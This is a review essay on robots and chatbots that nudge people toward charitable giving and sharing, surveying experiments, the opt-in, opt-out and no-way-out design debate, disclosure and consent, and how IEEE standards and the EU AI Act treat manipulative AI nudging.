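In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the content of a robot's appeal affects how much people give. Students at George Mason University typed up invoices to earn nine tickets in a lottery for a $50 gift card. Pepper, a humanoid robot, then told them about a fund for students in difficulty. It told one group that helping people in need is a moral principle that applies to everyone. It told the other group that they had responsibilities as friends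 and fellow students, a message based on Confucian role ethics. The robot then shut down so that the students could decide in private how many tickets to donate. Among the 61 students in the analysis, the median donation was four tickets after the appeal to principle and seven after the appeal to roles.

The evidence for this difference is weak. The result was barely significant (p = .048) on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and it would not have reached the usual .05 threshold on a two-tailed test. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show that either message increased giving. Kim and colleagues speculate that the appeal to principle may have put some students off, because those who felt closest to their fellow students gave the least after hearing it. They also caution that an appeal to roles could encourage favouritism when people have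 to choose between their own group and outsiders. It isn't clear that a robot makes anyone less parochial by raising money with the line "a fellow Patriot may be in need", which uses the university's nickname for its students.

The closest test of the sharing robot with children is Peter, Kühne and Barco's *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021). In the study, 61 children aged eight to ten took turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, the child and the robot could give away stickers. Children who saw a very generous robot gave away more stickers than those who saw a less generous one, and came to believe that more children give. The very generous robot made children more likely to give anything in the first round only, but its effect on how many stickers they gave was clearest in the last round.

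This fits the idea that children learn generosity from a robot's example, but the study compared two robots, so the stingier one may have reduced giving. This is plausible because Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, cite earlier research in which children shared less after watching a robot behave antisocially. The sticker study's design did not require either robot to smile at the child for sharing or look disappointed at a refusal, so it tests imitation more than the feedback that Borenstein and Arkin propose.

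Hu and colleagues studied whether adults pass on a robot's help. They recruited 401 people in the United States for an online game in which players collect tokens in a set of rooms. A player could get trapped until another player came to change the colour of the doors. A robot player freed some participants in each of the first two rounds. In the last two rounds, 67% and then 74% of these participants freed a trapped player whom they believed to be human, compared with 34% and 37% of people whom nobody had helped. Help from an apparently human player, actually a replay of earlier players' movements, had about the same effect.

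This is a large difference, but some of it may come from learning how the game works. The instructions didn't mention that players could get trapped or free each other, and being rescued shows a player both. People who hadn't helped most often said they hadn't noticed the problem, and others said they didn't know they could help. Hu and colleagues also analysed the data without 45 such participants, but the remaining people in the unhelped group still hadn't been rescued themselves. The robot was also just an icon on a screen.

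Robots inspire less generosity in other settings. In experiments by Fangyuan Chen and Szu-chi Huang, which ScienceBlog describes, people who watched robots clean up after a mudslide were less likely to donate to a clothing drive than those who watched humans do it. Stories about robots disinfecting hospitals during the COVID pandemic had a similar effect on people's willingness to give or volunteer. Participants saw the robots as less courageous and less autonomous, and thought there was less need for human help. The experiments compared robots with human rescuers, so they don't show that watching a robot makes people less generous than watching nothing. They suggest that a robot's good example may influence people less when the robot risks nothing. Hu and colleagues' robot may have done better because it helped the participants personally.

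People also find it easy to ignore a robot that asks them to behave better. Ushijima, Satake and Kanda (2024), in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*, cite a study in which about half of 160 people kept using their phones while walking after a robot asked them to stop. A companion robot might have more influence over an owner who is attached to it, but the owner would also have more practice at ignoring its requests.

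*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2021) tested two nudges, and one worked. The researchers showed 136 people videos in which one animated robot gave battery power to another, then asked how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give the robot whose battery had run low. Participants offered 512 yen on average if the helpful act came at the end of the video and 409 if it came at the beginning. Adding a selfish robot for contrast made no significant difference. The study used no real money, and generosity to an animated robot may not carry over to people.

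### Whether the robot needs a body

Borenstein and Arkin expect a physical robot to influence people more than an app would, because it can use gesture and touch. One study with children casts some doubt on this. Ali Mehenni and colleagues (2020), in *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, had 91 French-speaking children aged five to ten talk to a Pepper robot, a Google Home smart speaker or a human. In the first results, both machines influenced the children more than the human did. The smart speaker has no face or arms, so its influence can't have come from facial expressions, gesture or touch.

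Written appeals can also persuade people to give. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short posts for cancer charities, some written by humans and some by the language model GPT-4.5, without revealing who wrote which. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, even though the human writers were competing for a cash prize. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity increased donations only in the second experiment.

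The differences are a fraction of a cent per post. Because everyone saw both kinds of post and had one small bonus to divide, the experiments mainly show which appeals attracted the money rather than whether the model made people more generous overall. Still, GPT-4.5 is much less capable than current models, and it had this effect without a voice, a body or any conversation.

Conversation may add social pressure. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, had 29 people discuss donations to Save the Children with five chatbots. When the chatbots resembled the participant in age, ethnicity, gender and occupation, the average donation rose from $0.23 before the chat to $1.04 after it, out of a possible $5. With dissimilar chatbots, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, which wasn't quite statistically significant. The sample was tiny,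 and the study had no control group that simply thought about the charity for the same length of time. Four participants said they had felt pressured to donate. As with the appeal to fellow students, the chatbots seemed to work best when they drew on people's loyalty to others like themselves.

Making a chatbot more humanlike doesn't always make people more willing to donate. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave one version of an animal charity's chatbot a name, an avatar and a story about its love of animals. The 76 students in the analysis were no more willing to donate to it than to a plain version, and the personal touches led to more negative attitudes. But about 82% of the students pledged the full $10 from a raffle they had entered, so neither version had much room to increase donations.

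A machine therefore doesn't need a body to influence giving. A body might still add to the effect, which could be tested by delivering the same appeal through a robot, a speaker and a screen, and comparing the donations. Its value may also depend on the task. A three-year-old can't read an appeal on a phone as an adult can, and a machine that responds to toy-sharing has to detect who is holding the toy. A camera and a friendly voice might be enough for that, but without a body the machine could hardly join in the game.

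### Lasting changes in character

Almost all of these experiments measured behaviour within minutes of the robot's or chatbot's influence. Hu and colleagues' game took about 14 minutes, and the session with Feng and colleagues' chatbots about 28. A person may put an extra coin in a bucket because a talking head is a novelty, or donate more tickets because that seems to be what the experimenters want. Both reasons would disappear over a year of living with the same robot. The effect could also grow, if small acts of generosity become habits, but a single session can't show which would happen.

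Borenstein and Arkin doubted that the companion robots of 2016 would have a lasting effect on anyone's character, and thought they were far more likely to change someone's mood or attitude. To test for a lasting effect on character, researchers would have to place robots in some homes and not others for several months, remove them, and later observe how people from both groups treat strangers.

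## How much control the user should have, and who decides

If a robot could change its owner's character, it would matter a great deal whether the owner could switch the nudging off. Borenstein and Arkin introduce the issue with Pleo, a robotic dinosaur that cries as though in pain when someone pushes it over. An owner who finds the cries distressing may want to turn them off. But the cries presumably discourage rough treatment, and an owner who turns them off can keep pushing Pleo over undisturbed.

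### The three designs

With an "opt in" design, the robot doesn't nudge until the owner chooses a setting, such as reminders to give to charity. This respects the owner's autonomy and may be good business, because people can reject devices they feel unable to control. But the owners who turn on charity reminders will mostly be people who already want to give. Indifferent owners, the people a designer interested in social justice would most like to reach, will probably leave them off.

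With an "opt out" design, the robot nudges from the start and the owner can stop it. Borenstein and Arkin expect most owners to keep the original setting, so an ethical default could do society more good. As evidence, they cite the many employees who fail to join a pension scheme, even though joining takes almost no effort and would get them "free money" from their employer. Calboli, in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, gives a similar example from public health, where more people get vaccinated when the authorities book them an appointment they can cancel.

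A default would probably achieve less in a robot than in these examples. Employees who do nothing get a pension, and patients who do nothing at least have an appointment, but owners who do nothing only get a robot that keeps suggesting donations, each of which they still have to approve. A robot that gave away £10 a month until its owner objected would be closer to the pension, but many owners would consider that theft.

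Borenstein and Arkin take their main worry about opting out from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who calls it "subordination to the technology". Users may come to feel that a device controls them, when they wanted it to help them control their surroundings. An owner who discovers after a year that the robot has been nudging them all along could easily feel this way, even if the option to turn the nudging off was always there.

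Borenstein and Arkin expect this problem to be worse with a "no way out" design, in which the owner can avoid the nudging only by refusing to buy or use the robot. They don't endorse the design, but they say the belief that promoting justice matters more than the individual user's autonomy would justify it. They compare it to phones whose owners can't stop the police from using GPS tracking, and to speed limiters in some cars. They add that a robot might arguably have a duty to warn the authorities when it can reliably predict certain antisocial behaviour. Critics would object that such designs intrude on liberty and privacy.

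The option not to buy the robot also does little to protect people who didn't choose it, such as children or care-home residents. And a design that doesn't let users turn off the nudges weakens Borenstein and Arkin's claim that robotic nudges are reversible, since an owner could stop them only by giving up the robot's help and company.

### Whether a nudge can have no way out

A nudge has to leave every option open and be easy to avoid, and Borenstein and Arkin's own comparisons don't meet these conditions. A speed limiter stops the driver from going faster. Police tracking of a phone doesn't change how a choice looks to the phone's owner, and any effect it has on behaviour comes from fear of getting caught. A robot that reports its owner to the authorities helps enforce a rule. Some of these measures may be justified, but a designer would have to defend them as one defends a law, and couldn't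 argue that they are as mild as nudges.

The hard case is a prompt that the owner can ignore but can't silence. Many cars chime until the driver fastens the seat belt. The chime reminds some drivers to buckle up, but others do it just to stop the noise, and for them the chime is a small penalty. Similarly, a robot that mentions a charity once a month and accepts a refusal takes a few seconds of its owner's time, so it is still nudging even if nobody can disable the reminder. If it asks at every meal, follows the owner from room to room and goes quiet for a week after each donation, the owner is donating to make it stop, and the robot is no longer just nudging.

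The mild version has a different problem. If the prompt is easy to live with, few owners would bother to turn it off, so society gains little when the designer removes the off switch. But if many would, they evidently find the prompt a burden, which makes it harder to call a nudge.

### A robot that suggests donating

In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin list ten questions that bear on whether a nudge is acceptable:

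1. Is the person aware of the nudge, and how fully?
2. Does it engage rational thinking?
3. Can the person control whether and how it happens?
4. Can the person avoid it?
5. Is the resulting act likely to benefit the person?
6. Would the person see the act as a benefit?
7. Is the main intended beneficiary somebody else?
8. Does the person risk bad consequences by not going along with it?
9. Could it lead to a habit, or even an addiction?
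10. Is the person especially easy to manipulate, for example because of age, disability or poverty?

They don't say how to weigh the answers. A nudge to donate will often do badly on the fifth question, so a designer who treated every question as a requirement would rule out most pro-social nudges. It seems more sensible to demand better answers to the other questions when the person nudged has little to gain.

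Suppose a retired teacher lives alone with a companion robot. Once a week it suggests donating to a literacy charity, and it looks sad if she declines. It has learned that she gives more readily just after her grandchildren call, so it waits for those calls before asking.

If the user opted in, she knows about the reminders and can stop them, but may not know about their timing. If the manufacturer turned the reminders on, she may never have seen the setting, and may think the robot simply cares about literacy. If she can't opt out, she can refuse every week but can't stop the robot from asking or from looking sad when she does.

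Some of the answers are the same in all three designs. The charity's pupils are the main beneficiaries, although she may be glad to help them. She is old and possibly lonely, and Borenstein and Arkin list older adults and lonely people among those whom technology may easily manipulate. She may leave the reminders on for the same reason she donates, which is to avoid disappointing the robot. An off switch is least useful to people in this position. The gifts could also become a habit, and £10 a week is £520 a year.

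Separate controls would protect the teacher better than a single switch. She could keep the reminder but turn off the sad look, stop the robot from timing its requests to her mood, and set a yearly limit on her gifts. She also has to make these choices herself, because if her daughter sets up the robot and turns on the reminders, the teacher hasn't opted in.

### Disclosure and consent

Opting in means little if the owner doesn't know what the robot will do. Scholars disagree about how much people should know about a nudge: that it exists, what behaviour it encourages, which psychological effect it exploits, or what side effects it may have. They also disagree about whether nudgers must volunteer this information or people should watch out for nudges themselves. Calboli adds that someone who notices a default will still find it hard to tell how much it has influenced them.

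According to Calboli, a robot can recognise its user, so it could disclose more to one person than to another. It could also record how each person responds and work out which mix of nudging and disclosure is most effective. Calboli asks whether designers should allow this, but leaves the question open.

The teacher's robot could tell her that it is asking for a donation now because she tends to say yes after a family call. She might well give less as a result. A robot that adjusts its disclosures to maximise donations would then stop telling her, but would keep informing owners who don't mind. The owners most likely to object to the method would hear the least about it. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum level of disclosure that the robot can't lower.

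Owners might also ask for secrecy. Calboli imagines an obese person who believes that any transparency would ruin their attempt to lose weight, and who irrevocably chooses nudges that the robot will never reveal. Calboli compares this to Mill's case of people who sell themselves into slavery. The argument for secrecy is stronger here than with donations, because the person who gives up the information is also the person whose life the secrecy may save. Full disclosure has drawbacks too. Constant explanations could make the robot annoying, and people who feel watched may resist to reassert their freedom. Calboli offers no experiment on robots, so the size of these effects is unknown.

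In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that even a well-informed user may be unable to give informed consent. In medicine and research, people have to understand what they are agreeing to, and the decision has to be their own. Social robots make this difficult because they trigger reactions that people normally have to living things. Even infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and an adult can know that a robot isn't sad and still feel sorry for it.

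Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did menial tasks and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they believed the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. Others may have been deferring to the researchers who put the robot there, so the result doesn't show that people would obey a robot at home. But it suggests that knowing they can refuse may not be enough to keep users in control.

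Contracts don't solve the problem either. Berzuk and colleagues discuss parents who want a robot to help their autistic child but must accept the manufacturer's terms unchanged or go without. An owner faces much the same choice if a robot's nudges can't be turned off.

Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers narrow the gap between what a robot appears to be and what it is. They accept that some gap is unavoidable in a social robot, and that much of its influence may be harmless, but they insist that designers mustn't compromise the user's decision about whether to interact with the robot at all. A designer who followed this advice might keep the donation reminder but drop the sad eyes, and certainly wouldn't make the robot look hurt when its owner opens the settings menu. The robot could also ask for consent again after a month, when the owner knows what living with the nudges is like.

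### Whose values the robot should follow

Designers also have to decide whether a robot's foremost obligation is to its owner or to society, a question Borenstein and Arkin raise. They mention the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar gets his care robot to help him steal. Most people would want the robot to refuse. But society's interests can limit what a robot does for its owner without entitling the designer to try to make the owner a better person. For example, a robot could refuse to help its owner rob the neighbours without pressing the owner to give them money.

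The professional codes that Borenstein and Arkin consulted, including those of the engineering association IEEE and the computing association ACM, have no specific rule on whether designers may manipulate users, except perhaps for the users' safety. Researchers work under stricter rules. A university testing the donating robot on people would normally need approval from an ethics board and the participants' informed consent, but a company wouldn't need either to sell the same robot.

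Borenstein and Arkin also ask who has the moral authority to decide which causes are worthwhile. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, discuss robots that follow social norms, the behaviour that members of a group expect of one another. They show that the obvious answers to who should choose these norms all have drawbacks. If experts choose, they may impose their own idea of the good on users, for example through a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. If users vote, 51% can overrule the other 49%, and majorities have supported norms as unjust as racial segregation.

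A robot could instead learn from what people say and do, but people often follow norms they privately dislike. Coggins and Steinert cite research on American students, many of whom binge drank because they wrongly believed their friends approved. A robot that learned such a norm would make it look even more popular. Similarly, suppose most members of a church consider its building fund wasteful, but they all give to it because each thinks the others value it. A robot that learned from their giving would recommend the fund to newcomers.

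These problems are smaller for a robot with a single owner, who can choose the causes. But then the robot can only help its owner live up to values the owner already holds, so it can do little about an owner who is content to be unjust. A designer who wants to go further needs some authority over another adult's values, and Borenstein and Arkin don't say where that authority would come from.

In *A Metaethical Reflection* (2022), Borenstein, Arkin and Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University are more cautious, calling it "highly contentious and perhaps ethically dubious" to design technology deliberately to change people's behaviour. They studied whether a robot may deceive someone for that person's benefit, either when playing a board game with a child or when teaching an older adult to sort pills. They surveyed laypeople and ethics experts about how humans should act in these situations,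 and used the answers as a basis for programming robots. Several of Coggins and Steinert's objections apply to this method.

Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner recognise that people disagree about ethics, that parents disagree about how strict to be, and that values change over time. They add that a robot with more advanced reasoning may be less predictable, and that developing one would require so much trial and error that it would resemble an experiment on the people around it. They conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws or codes may be justifiable, but that there are too many concerns to deploy an "ethical" robot that "tries to reason like a human". They also want a wider range of people, including people with disabilities, to take part in design decisions.

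This conclusion would rule out a robot that weighs its owner's savings against the needs of strangers and decides how hard to press the owner to donate. It wouldn't rule out a fixed weekly reminder to donate, because that involves no moral reasoning by the robot. AI systems have become much better at discussing moral problems since 2022, which weakens the technical part of the objection but doesn't help answer who should choose the robot's values.

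### Standards and laws

IEEE began work on P7008, a standard for nudging machines, in June 2017. *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the IEEE document that authorised the project, defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition because it doesn't require the user's options to stay open.

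IEEE planned to finish P7008, its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, by August 2019, but it was still an active draft in August 2026. According to the project's page, the standard now covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". Organisations would have to follow set design processes and produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps against potential harm. This could require a manufacturer to record why it gave a robot sad eyes, but the published scope doesn't specify whether nudging should be opt in or opt out.

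The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own draft, number 25029, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It gives definitions, guidelines and requirements for "AI-enhanced nudging", which it treats as a kind of digital nudge. The term "digital nudge" fits a message on a screen more obviously than a robot's tap on the arm.

IEEE published a related document, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (number 7014.1), in June 2026. It only makes recommendations, and it covers simulated empathy in general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, assistants or partners. A robot that runs on such a product and looks sad when its owner won't donate would plausibly fall within its scope, although the published summary mentions neither robots nor nudging.

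The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and its ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

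For the ban to apply, the system must also distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, according to the current wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The harm may fall on the person manipulated or on someone else. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they left this ban unchanged and added two others, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

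Lawyers disagree about how much good intentions matter under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggests that the ban applies only if someone intends significant harm, so manipulation for the user's benefit could be legal. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, which covers a technique's effect as well as its objective and requires only that harm be reasonably likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that legislators deliberately extended the ban to unintended distortion. A manufacturer therefore couldn't rely on a charitable purpose alone.

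Most pro-social nudges would still be legal, because they do no significant harm. A robot is very unlikely to break this rule by getting a parent to leave the desk, getting a child to share a toy, or asking the teacher for £10. It could break the rule if she gave away her savings, because a recital of the Act, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, counts sufficiently serious damage to a person's financial interests as significant harm. The ban has no exception for harm that benefits a charity. The robot's technique would matter too. A plain reminder isn't manipulative, but pretending to be sad and waiting for a vulnerable moment might be.

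A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique, so it might protect the teacher more easily. It is unclear from the wording whether loneliness alone counts as a social situation.

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for this reason, the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans. They also list transparency and user control among the safeguards the maker of a potentially manipulative chatbot could adopt. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that lets owners opt in and explains its robot's methods would be in a better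 position than one that gives owners no way to opt out.

A nudge that the AI Act allows can still break other EU laws. For example, a robot that recommends a heart charity because of its owner's family history uses personal health information, so the company responsible would need a legal basis under data protection law.
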